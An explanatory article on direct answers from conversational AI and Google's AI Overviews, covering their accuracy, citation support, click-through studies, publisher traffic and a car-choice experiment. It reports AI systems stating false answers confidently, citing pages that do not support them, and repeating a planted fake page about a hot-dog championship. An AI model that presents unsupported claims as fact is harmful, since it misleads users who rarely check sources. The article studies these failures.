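# Direct answers from conversational AI: usefulness, reliability and verification

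## From lists of links to direct answers

Search engines traditionally respond to a question with a ranked list of web pages that may contain the answer. A direct answer states the answer itself, with or without links to sources. Search engines have shown short direct answers for years, in boxes that contain a definition, a fact or a sentence copied from a web page. Large language models, programs trained on text that write replies by predicting what comes next, extended the practice to almost any question. OpenAI introduced the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that usually appear at the top of its results page, according to Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search*.

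A direct answer saves readers the time it takes to pick a page from a list of links, open it, find the relevant passage and often compare it with another. But readers who skip these steps don't see the pages, so they have little to help them notice when the answer is wrong. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether the time saved is worth this risk.

### One question, two kinds of reply

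In March 2020, Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, received a text message from a friend who needed medical attention but was unsure about going to an emergency room for fear of catching COVID-19. Bender searched Google for a 24-hour advice nurse, a nurse who answers medical questions by telephone. She told UW News that Google showed snippets from several websites, one of which contained a number for the University of Washington. Bender forwarded the number. After a long hold, her friend reached a nurse who could not help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan.

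The number was real and the institution reputable, but the snippet did not say who could call. In the United States, the advice line a person can use depends on their hospital or insurer. Bender and Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the same university, later used the question as a test case. Their paper *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) compared three ways of asking it. A human information specialist might well know about the restriction from earlier enquiries and would ask about the person's insurance. Link-based search returns results whose web addresses name the organisations behind them, so the user has a chance of noticing that each number belongs to a different provider. Shah and Bender predicted that a chatbot built on a language model would probably produce something that looked like a phone number, perhaps with a link to a page that did not contain it, and would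 not mention who could call. Many web pages invite "you" to call at any hour, and that wording alone does not show who is eligible.

That prediction concerned a model that could not reliably link its answers to source pages. Current chatbots search the web first, and on this question they could do better than a list of links. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may use saved memories when it searches. For example, if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it searches for vegan ones. Similarly, a user who had once mentioned their insurer might get the right nurse line on the first try. A user who had not could have the same problem as Bender's friend, unless the model asked about insurance or listed several nurse lines.

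### How a chatbot with web access answers

A language model on its own does not retrieve information, although people still often think it does, as *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) notes. Retrieval-augmented generation connects a model to a search engine. The system runs a search and places the text it finds in the model's input, and the model writes its reply from that text. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. If it does not search, its reply relies only on training data and may already be out of date.

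Once a search begins, the system rewrites the question into queries. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells. ChatGPT might first send a search company the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, the narrower "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google calls its version "query fan-out", and its *AI features and your website* describes this as several related searches across subtopics and data sources. This rewriting can change the question. ChatGPT estimates a user's location from their internet address, and a virtual private network can make the estimate wrong, so a search for a local nurse line may return results for the wrong city. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists a related fault in AI Mode, the company's chat-style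 search, which can carry context from one question into another that the user meant to keep separate.

Next, a search engine retrieves pages, and it may select bad ones. Google uses the term "data void" for a subject with so little good material on the web that weak or satirical pages rise to the top. Google also warns that if the great majority of pages on a topic take one view, the reply may take it too. In the advice nurse example, the most likely error is retrieving an old page with a phone number that no longer works.

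The model then has to interpret what the search found. Google acknowledges that its systems may misinterpret a page or miss context. A hospital page might show the phone number in large type and say three paragraphs later that the line is only for members. A reply that gives the number but leaves out the restriction repeats the mistake of the 2020 snippet, which did not involve a chatbot.

*Information literacy and chatbots as search* (Emily Bender, 2024) describes two further faults that can arise when the model writes the reply. The model can add wording that comes from its training data instead of the retrieved pages, and it can leave things out. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen marks them. Google trains AI Mode with a method that rewards statements likely to be accurate and supported by the retrieved material, but it still warns that replies may, in rare cases,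 confidently present false information.

The links under a Google answer can include pages its models found while generating the response, as well as pages they retrieved beforehand. A link can therefore lead to a page that resembles the sentence beside it but doesn't contain the claim. OpenAI warns that citations, like search results, can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer.

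Small error rates add up over such a chain. If each of the five steps succeeded 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). This calculation simplifies real systems, in which a later step can also correct an earlier one, as when ChatGPT reads its first results and sends a better query.

### Accuracy, support and verifiability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are true. An answer is supported, or "grounded" in some studies, if the pages it cites contain what it asserts, whether or not that is true. Verifiability is how easily a user can check an answer against its sources, so it depends partly on the user.

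An answer can be true even when the cited source doesn't support it. For example, a chatbot might give the correct nurse line for the user's plan but cite the hospital's page on visitor parking. The number works, but a user who opens the link can't confirm it. A source can also support an answer that is false. If the hospital closed the line last year and never updated its contact page, a user who checks that page will find the number and become more confident in it. Even equally well-supported answers can differ in how easy they are to verify. A user can check the number in seconds on a short contact page, but a link to an eighty-page member handbook probably won't settle the matter.

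An answer can be supported by a source without being true. In 2021, for example, Google responded to the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a snippet naming Kannada, which around 40 million people speak in the south of the country. The snippet came from a web page, but the question has no true answer, and a person would have challenged it, as Bender pointed out to UW News.

Google says AI Overviews show only information that high-quality web results support, and concludes that they generally do not "hallucinate" as other language-model products might. That claim is about whether web results support an answer, which is different from whether the answer is correct. Measuring how often AI Overviews are correct requires questions with known answers.

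### The dilemma and the domain expert

Three German computer scientists, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020), named the dispute in *The dilemma of the direct answer*. They traced how search engines moved from compiling sources that match a query to recommending a single source, and then to extracting an answer from it. According to the paper, users seem to prefer direct answers, but the drawbacks for both users and developers are greater than they first appear. A single answer is convenient, but it takes more care to scrutinise than several because users have nothing to compare it with, and people who want convenience are unlikely to take that care.

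Matthias Hagen told MIT Technology Review, "The answer to most questions is 'It depends.'" Benno Stein went further and argued that even perfect technology would not give perfect answers, since for many questions nobody knows what a good answer would be. He suggested that search engines present the reasons for and against different views, but he saw that this might fail because people who never click through to the second page of results will not want to read competing arguments either. This creates a dilemma, since the obvious fixes all make direct answers less convenient, and convenience is what made them attractive. A later paper from Potthast's group, *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023), was more hopeful about the gains. It describes generated answers as a fourth generation of web search that could spare users the mental work of condensing several sources into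 one. It also notes that a system that combines sources can produce information that none of them contains, which makes the model a source in its own right.

A group at Google Research had proposed going much further in the direction that worried Potthast and his co-authors. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) observe that people with a question want to consult an expert but have to make do with a search engine. They see the ranked list as a symptom of this problem, because it gives users several possible answers and leaves them to choose. Language models could already write an answer, but Metzler and colleagues called them dilettantes. A model can learn that the sky is blue, but it has no record of which documents contain this claim, so it cannot justify what it writes.

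They proposed replacing indexing, retrieval and ranking with a single model. It would learn how words relate to documents as well as to each other, so that it could produce a sentence together with the document that supports it. By "domain expert" they meant a system whose replies match a human expert's in quality, "with or without actual 'understanding'". In their example, a user asks about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns relevant documents with extracts. A language model alone returns a coherent paragraph that gives no sense of how authoritative or complete it is. The system they imagined returns a similar paragraph with references. They wanted replies to draw on authoritative sources, show where information came from, avoid bias, represent a range of perspectives and use language the reader can follow, but they admitted that even defining a measure of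 these qualities is a hard research problem.

*Rethinking Search* also anticipated a problem with citations. The easy way to provide them is to add a separate citing step to an ordinary model, but the references that step finds may not match the text the model writes. Google's products have since adopted the paper's goal without its most radical idea. AI Overviews combine a language model with Google's existing ranking systems and index.

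### Shah and Bender's objection

Shah and Bender wrote *Situating Search* in reply to Metzler and colleagues and to two other Google projects of 2021, the chatbot LaMDA and the system MUM. Their technical argument was that a language model learns only from the form of text, so it has no access to meaning, and that trying to make it reason about arithmetic or time is a "category error" rather than an unsolved problem. Later systems have made this argument outdated. Models now work through multi-step problems, and by March 2025 Google was using a model's reasoning for mathematical questions in AI Mode, with a warning that errors still occur. Bender's 2024 statement that a correct answer from a language model is "just by chance" fits poorly with a system that reads relevant pages before it writes.

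The two authors considered their conceptual argument more important, and it does not depend on the technical one. Bender maintains that even a chatbot that reliably gave correct answers would be a bad tool for finding information. Her argument assumes that searching is also a way of learning and of judging sources, that a fluent answer hides its origin, and that users seldom check. If all three assumptions hold, direct answers leave people worse at noticing errors and less practised at finding things out, even when most of the answers are true.

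For the first premise, Shah and Bender draw on earlier research into why people search. The simplest reason is to look up a fact, but people also search to learn and to investigate. Shah and Bender use a scheme of 16 search strategies that combine four either-or choices, such as whether a person already knows what they want or hopes to recognise it on sight. A tenant looking for help to avoid eviction, for example, could find government offices, religious and secular charities, and predatory firms on the web. A list of results shows this range, but a synthesised answer with one or two links hides it, so the tenant does not learn that some of the offers are traps. Bender's later example is a medical query that returns a university medical center, the health site WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. People who repeatedly see such sources side by side learn which to trust,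 and the forum may also offer them company, which a summary cannot.

Metzler and colleagues would reply that people don't want the burden of sorting through a list, and Google presents AI Overviews as a starting point with links for anyone who wants to go deeper. Much searching is also simple lookup, and Shah and Bender accept that a dialogue agent can help when users know exactly what they are after. Bender herself uses a voice assistant in her kitchen to convert units. But they warn that a confident wrong answer to a lookup question could do serious harm, citing other researchers' example of a person on the painkiller OxyContin who asks how many drinks they can have that evening. An experiment can settle whether people learn less from answers than from links by testing them on the topic afterwards, but whether a search tool should teach its users about sources when they only want a phone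 number is a question of values.

An obvious reply to the second premise is to cite the sources. Metzler and colleagues asked for this in 2021, and chatbots with web access now do it. Bender responds that even when the links are there, a finished summary discourages people from opening them. Polished prose may add to the effect. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) examined Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and found that their replies averaged 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and generally appeared informative and useful, whether or not they were. Current systems write at least as well. Researchers can test this premise too, by counting how many statements the cited pages support and measuring how citations affect readers' trust.

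The third premise is empirical. Only 1% of Google users who came across an AI Overview clicked a link inside it, according to a Pew Research Center study reported in Communications of the ACM. The figure shows that few people open the sources, but not how many ended up believing something false, since many questions are trivial and some users will have checked elsewhere. More checking might not solve the problem either. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people each completed four tasks using web search and a chat system, which one participant called ChatGPT. Participants said they knew they were accepting a higher risk of misinformation in exchange for less effort. Over the 88 sessions, the correlation between using at least one checking tactic and answering correctly was 0.03, effectively zero. The study is small, and people may check most when a question is hard, which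 could hide a benefit. Even so, the result is a problem for both sides of the debate, because link-based search also relies on users to tell good pages from bad. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) points out that people who do not know a topic may be unable to tell that an answer about it is wrong or one-sided.

Another reply to the argument as a whole is that web pages also contain errors. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) put yes-or-no health questions to several search engines and found that 10 to 15% of the responses in their results were incorrect. Many pages on the right topic gave no clear answer. A further reply is that reading search results takes time. In the same study, a simulated Google user who stopped at the first clear answer had to go through about two results, and a diligent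 one who waited for three answers needed about five. *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (2023) makes the general point that search takes time and mental effort even though users pay no money for it. Shah and Bender do not defend search engines as they are, and their paper criticises the way commercial interests and racial bias shape results. Bender's answer is that changing a bad system does not necessarily improve it. That is fair, but a chatbot should still be compared with the search engine people would otherwise have used, including its errors and the time it takes.

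Bender has another argument against judging these systems by their accuracy. She writes that a system that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will trust it more and be less able to catch the remaining 5%. But the less accurate system makes ten times as many errors, so the more accurate one leaves more people with false beliefs only if they accept its errors more than ten times as readily. That would require users to catch more than nine in ten of the less accurate system's mistakes. The more accurate system also gives nearly twice as many correct answers. Bender may still be right about particular subjects, where one undetected mistake does more harm than many useful answers do good. In those subjects, the share of wrong answers that people accept matters as much as the share of answers that are wrong.

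## Google's AI Overviews: accuracy, sources and what users gain

More people see AI Overviews than any other AI-written answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite Google's July 2025 figure of more than 2 billion users. They point out that people choose to open a chatbot, whereas an overview appears above the links after an ordinary search. Some readers may not realise that a model wrote it.

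Late in 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story that mentioned the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. The overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Directly below it was a Daily Mail article about his death. The New York Times reported this in April 2026, in an article that The Star reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The newspaper had asked Oumi, a start-up that builds software for checking AI models' output, to test how common such errors are.

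### The Oumi test

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled to test models. It ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

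*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the overviews were tested. Software entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and downloaded the linked passages. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with the known answer. HallOumi++, one of Oumi's own models, then checked whether the linked passages supported each of the overview's claims. Staff reviewed a small sample of these judgements by hand. On 25 accurate overviews they found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, though 25 is too few to rule out a noticeably higher error rate.

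Two of the wrong answers show that links can differ in how well they help a reader catch a mistake. When Oumi asked in what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that gave no date, an inexact travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader who opened all three would have learned only that something was wrong. When asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview said there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's own website, where a reader would have found him listed.

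Between October and February, the overviews became more accurate but harder to verify. The Times reported that the links did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. With accuracy at 85% in October and 91% in February, about 54% of all answers were both correct and fully supported in October (0.85 × 0.63) and about 40% in February (0.91 × 0.44).

Webb's account shows that this comparison rests on far fewer than 4,326 searches. Oumi could check support only when every link pointed to a passage that its software could find, and it had usable results from both rounds for just 158 questions. The newspaper described 37% and 56% as shares of the correct overviews in that group, but they were shares of all the overviews in it. Correcting this makes little difference, since the proportion that was right and fully supported still fell from 52% to 38%. With so few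 questions, the margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 11 points either way, if the two rounds count as independent samples. Support probably did decline, but it is uncertain by how much. The February level is more reliable because Oumi could check 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews, of which 39% were right and fully supported.

"Fully supported" is a strict standard because a single unsupported claim fails the whole overview, even if that claim is irrelevant to the user's question. Of the 4,876 individual claims, 67% were supported. Oumi also checked claims only against the passage that a link highlights, and text further down the same page may confirm them. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may use other parts of the page, or sources that Google does not display. That matters for judging the model, but it does little to help a reader who follows the link and doesn't find the claim.

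Support fell even though accuracy rose. Webb notes that others have seen newer reasoning models produce more unsupported claims, and suggests that something similar happened here. Another possibility is that a stronger model retains more information from its training and adds it to the overview. This information would often be true, but no link would support it.

Google rejected the findings. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own fact-checked selection of about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about three points of each other. This largely answers the complaint about wrong answers, but it does not show that the test resembles ordinary searching, because both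 sets contain the same kind of question.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one model had failed to answer, which raises the error rate. On the other hand, every question has one short, undisputed answer, which many real searches lack. The 91% accuracy figure covers only the answer to the question asked, since Oumi did not check the other claims in each overview. The test shows how overviews handle difficult trivia, so their error rate on everyday searches could be lower or higher.

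### From an error rate to a number of errors

The Times also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) uses the same test but gives an upper figure of 225 billion a year, which is half that rate. The first calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, and the second figure is consistent with half of them doing so.

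Measurements of the share of searches that show an overview vary widely. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found overviews on 67% of a fixed set of queries run in the United States in 2025. In an experiment with American volunteers in early 2026, described below, the share was 41%.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), found that 18% of searches by a panel of American adults in March 2025 produced an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues found overviews on only 13.7% of trending queries in March and April 2026. Trending queries are often just a name or a sports fixture, and queries that began with a question word produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries.

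| Searches measured | Share with an overview | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All searches (the Times's assumption) | 100% | 51 million |
| Fixed set of US queries, 2025 | 67% | 34 million |
| US volunteers' own searches, early 2026 | 41% | 21 million |
| US panel's own searches, March 2025 | 18% | 9 million |
| US trending queries, spring 2026 | 13.7% | 7 million |

Even the lowest of these figures is large, but all of them are based on American shares applied to searches worldwide and a 9% error rate from deliberately difficult questions. If overviews made mistakes on 3% of ordinary searches, every number in the last column would be a third as large.

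The estimate also has no baseline. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results, which also contain errors. The number of wrong overviews therefore does not measure how many more false answers people get than they would from links.

### Newer measurements of support and sources

Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the text into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. One overview, for example, described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would only loop around it.

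This 11% rate of unsupported claims is a third of the rate Oumi found. The queries differed, and Xu and colleagues searched whole pages, while Oumi searched only the linked passages. Yet 41.9% of Xu and colleagues' overviews had support for every claim, close to Oumi's 39%. Length probably explains much of this similarity. Xu and colleagues' overviews contained about 13 claims each, compared with about three in Oumi's sample, so each overview had many more chances to include an unsupported claim.

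The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The researchers did not download pages from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, so they counted claims that came from there as unsupported. They estimate that the rate could be as low as 5.3% if those pages confirmed all of these claims. Weather forecasts also changed between the time Google wrote an overview and the time the researchers fetched the page. Support was highest for health, at 94.8%, but a single health error can be serious. Aral and colleagues cite an overview that reversed a study's finding about infections after abortion.

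Xu and colleagues did not check whether claims were true, so their results do not update Oumi's accuracy figure, which describes the product in February 2026. Google already had a stronger model by the time Oumi published. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's on one independent index.

Researchers disagree about the quality of the sources that overviews cite. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited more low-credibility sites, and fewer small ones, than ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found that overviews cited more credible sites, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for sites on the first page of results. However, about half of the first-page links went to social media and similar platforms, and people mostly click near the top, where the first three links averaged 0.75. The two teams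 used different queries and ratings, but the choice of ratings does not fully explain the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues got a similar result with ratings from the database that Aral's team had used. Google may also have changed how it selects sources.

AI Overviews can draw on good sources on average and still give a false answer to a particular query. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had invented. A day later Google ranked him first and cited the championship. Adriance told the Times that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do", which is a fair description of this one. But the trick worked because no other page covered the subject, and the same can be true of a small company or a little-known person. Politically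 charged topics may carry their own risks. *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presents Australian research that found what the title states.

Google warns under each overview that AI can make mistakes and advises readers to double-check, but such warnings may not protect it from responsibility. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

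### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied the effects of overviews by removing them from some participants' search results. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension also randomly assigned participants to three groups. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. For a second group of 374, the extension removed every overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

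The marketing news site PPC Land reported the results from the paper's June 2026 revision. On searches that called for an overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.37 unpaid links to other websites per search, compared with 0.62 for the second group, who did not see it. This was a 39.8% reduction. The overviews also raised the share of searches that ended without a visit to another site from 54% to 73%, a relative increase of 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements did not change.

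Several checks support the result. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the extension did not alter their behaviour. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there was one. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said the researchers swapped the two groups after the first two weeks and found consistent results.

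The 39.8% figure applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches, the April draft reports 0.52 clicks per search with overviews switched on and 0.64 with them hidden, a fall of about 19%. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, and those further down made no measurable difference. However, Google decides where overviews appear, so the searches with an overview at the top may also have differed from those with one further down.

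Google has argued that the clicks people still make after reading an overview are more valuable. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often visitors went straight back to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds or how long they stayed. The visits that overviews prevented would apparently have been as engaged as the ones that remained.

The Pew study shows a similar pattern in ordinary browsing. Chapekis and colleagues followed 900 American adults through 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. People clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one, and ended their browsing session in 26%, compared with 16%. The study was observational, so the searches that produced overviews may have been ones that needed fewer clicks anyway, but the differences remained after the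 researchers allowed for the length and form of each query and for individual habits. The researchers collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the original searches, so some pages had probably changed.

Few people opened the cited sources in either study. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside overviews attracted about 8% of clicks. Pew's 1% is the share of visits that led to a click on one of the first three sources. Measured as a share of clicks, Pew's result is similar, at roughly one in nine.

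### The people who left AI Mode

In the AI Mode group, a direct answer replaced the results page altogether, and far more people dropped out than in the other two groups. Many uninstalled the extension. Others installed a second extension that added a code to each search to force Google to show a plain list of links. Agarwal and Sen counted both as dropping out.

This undermines the random assignment, because the people who stayed were probably those who minded AI Mode least. Even they rated Google much lower than the control group did, by 1.14 points out of five for overall satisfaction and 1.15 for the quality of information. If everyone had stayed, the ratings would probably have been even lower. Those who stayed clicked on an average of 0.36 external links per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, so the number of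 clicks per question was probably even lower.

The extension sent participants to AI Mode without their choosing it, even when they only wanted to reach a particular website. Their low ratings therefore do not show that people dislike chatbots in general, or that they would dislike one they had opened themselves to ask a question.

### What satisfaction scores can miss

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easy it was to find things. The control group and the group without overviews gave almost identical scores, around 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic from publishers without measurably improving users' experience.

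This is strong evidence against a large benefit that users notice. The AI Mode ratings show that the survey could detect a big change, and the scores were precise enough to rule out all but small differences between the other two groups. The evidence against a small benefit is weaker. Agarwal told Seufert that an overview might make a search slightly more convenient in a way that people forget within two weeks.

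The time saved may be small. In the April draft, people without overviews made about 7.6 more clicks over two weeks on the searches concerned. If each extra visit took a minute, the overviews saved each person roughly half a minute a day. Few people would notice that or change a rating because of it, but it would add up to a great deal of time across hundreds of millions of users. Savings could be larger on harder tasks. In two laboratory experiments that Aral and colleagues cite, search tools built on language models halved the time people needed.

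The survey also could not show whether people came away with correct answers. Agarwal and Sen's registration of the experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, scrolling and time on pages as the main outcomes and attitudes towards search as a secondary one, but includes no test of what participants believed. Someone who reads a wrong date in an overview and never discovers the error will probably rate the information highly. Overviews could also have given people more correct answers than they would have found themselves without changing the ratings. To find out, researchers would have to hide overviews at random and then ask people questions with known answers.

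### Accepting imperfect answers

Recent interviews suggest that many people know direct answers are sometimes wrong but have decided that the time saved is worth the risk. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which all 20 participants said they preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher for information. "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect," said Nick Hagar, one of the researchers. In a separate study of 53 people, interviewed by the Center for News, Technology, and Innovation, participants said they liked being able to tailor the information to their interests. Both groups complained about the advertisements, paywalls and clutter on news sites.

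The Northwestern participants used chatbots to get a general sense of a subject but still turned to established news outlets for deeper research or important stories. This is sensible if people can tell in advance which questions are important. However, the samples are small, and what people say in interviews may differ from what they do.

A reader may accept an error rate of one in ten for trivia without realising that the answer in front of them is wrong. Readers can also misjudge the error rate. Some of the Northwestern participants scanned the citations for names such as CNN and took them as a sign that the answer was reliable, often without opening the link. Showing people how often overviews are wrong on the kind of question they are asking could help them decide whether to accept the risk, but Google does not publish accuracy figures by subject. Xu and colleagues call for performance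 targets of this sort.

The interviews also concern people who chose to use AI for news, whereas a Google user who gets an overview without asking for one may not have thought about the risk at all.

### The sites that supply the answers

An overview depends on pages written by other people, many of whom need visitors. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited. When a reader stops at the overview, a page with ads earns nothing from that search, even if it supplied the answer.

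*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how much search traffic Wikipedia lost because of the overviews. Google introduced them by default in the United States in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. The researchers used this gap to compare search traffic to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the German and French versions of the same articles. Before May, traffic to the English articles had closely tracked traffic to the other two versions. Afterwards, it fell by 5.45% relative to German and by 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

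The 5% loss is an average that includes many searches without an overview, which may explain why it is much smaller than Agarwal and Sen's 39.8%. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, Google handles about 90% of searches, and Aral and colleagues found overviews on 42% of their American queries in 2024. Multiplying these shares suggests that overviews appeared on about 15% of the relevant searches. A 5% loss overall would then mean a fall of roughly a third on the searches that had one. This estimate is rough because searches that lead to Wikipedia may produce overviews more or less often than others.

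AI Overviews do not harm every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit does not usually rank near the top of ordinary results, but overviews often cite it, so it may gain readers it would not otherwise have reached.

Individual publishers report much heavier losses. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. Overviews cannot account for the whole decline, because two of those three years came before they launched in the United States. Xu and colleagues write that the travel blog The Planet D lost 90% of its traffic after the launch and then closed. The timing is consistent with an effect from overviews, but one site's history cannot show how much of the loss came from them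 rather than from changes in Google's ranking or readers' move to chatbots.

Xu and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which publishers that lose income produce less original reporting, Google relies more on posts by ordinary users, and the overviews become less reliable. Nobody has yet shown this happening across the web, but something similar occurs where there is little local news. CJR describes research by Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, who found that queries about places without local news, such as a request for a county's crime statistics, returned shorter and less specific overviews that relied on large databases. Many publishers have also tried to block AI companies from collecting their pages, which leaves fewer sources for the overviews to use.

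Regulators have focused on letting publishers choose whether their text appears in overviews. In the spring of 2026, a site could keep its text out only through settings that also affected how it appeared in ordinary search. The UK's competition authority has proposed a separate opt-out, but Agarwal and Sen doubt that it would restore much traffic. Google could still write an overview from other sites' pages, and it would still appear above the link to the publisher that opted out. Licence fees could replace some lost advertising income, but large publishers are better placed to negotiate them, and a fee does not bring in readers who might later subscribe. The researchers also suggest making the links to sources more prominent. Agarwal told Seufert that Google has begun to do this with carousels of links inside overviews, though their effect on clicks is not yet known.

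## Choosing a car with a search engine or a language model

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ended up with the right answers, which the experiment that hid AI Overviews did not. The four researchers, all at Microsoft Research, ran two randomised experiments on choosing a car in the spring of 2023 and released a first account that year as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. The language models they used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-3, are now several generations old, but the findings on how people respond to a wrong answer are probably less dated.

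### Five pairs of SUVs

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine running a delivery service in a city. In each of five tasks, participants compared two SUVs and chose the one with more cargo space relative to its length, because a delivery vehicle has to hold packages and fit into parking spaces. Cargo space meant the room behind the driver's seat with all other seats folded down, so each task had one right answer.

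One group used a search tool based on Bing, which returned links with short descriptions. The other typed questions into a tool based on GPT-3.5, which replied in prose without links and had no memory of earlier questions. Both groups could make up to ten searches per task.

The first four tasks paired popular SUVs at random, and GPT-3.5 usually got these right. The fifth task was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, which made it look smaller than the other vehicle even though it was roomier.

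People using the model took an average of 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search tool. They made slightly fewer queries (1.9 per task, compared with 2.5) but asked for more in each. Their queries contained an average of 3.4 of the five elements the researchers counted (the two vehicles, the two measurements and the calculation), compared with 1.8 for the search tool. People rarely compare vehicles in ordinary searches. Of the 2022 Bing queries about best-selling SUVs that the researchers examined, fewer than one in 200 named two vehicles.

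On the four easy tasks, the model group chose correctly 95.3% of the time and the search group 92.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the fifth task, only 47% of the model group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group.

The model group still rated their experience higher, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10 for the search group. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, even though just over half of the model group had received wrong data minutes earlier.

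### What people did with the wrong answer

The researchers counted how many queries each of the 51 people in the model group made on the fifth task.

| Queries | Participants | Got correct data, chose correctly | Got wrong data, chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Two | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 | 0 |

All 27 people who got wrong data chose the wrong vehicle, and none of them asked about the data again. All 24 who got correct data chose the right vehicle, so the group's 47% accuracy was the share of people who got correct data.

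The 11 people in the last row had split the comparison into smaller questions, which GPT-3.5 answered correctly. They were not following up on a suspicious answer, so the row doesn't show that checking helped. Wording also mattered. Among people who asked only once, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer had tended to rewrite it, though they had no way of knowing that this would help.

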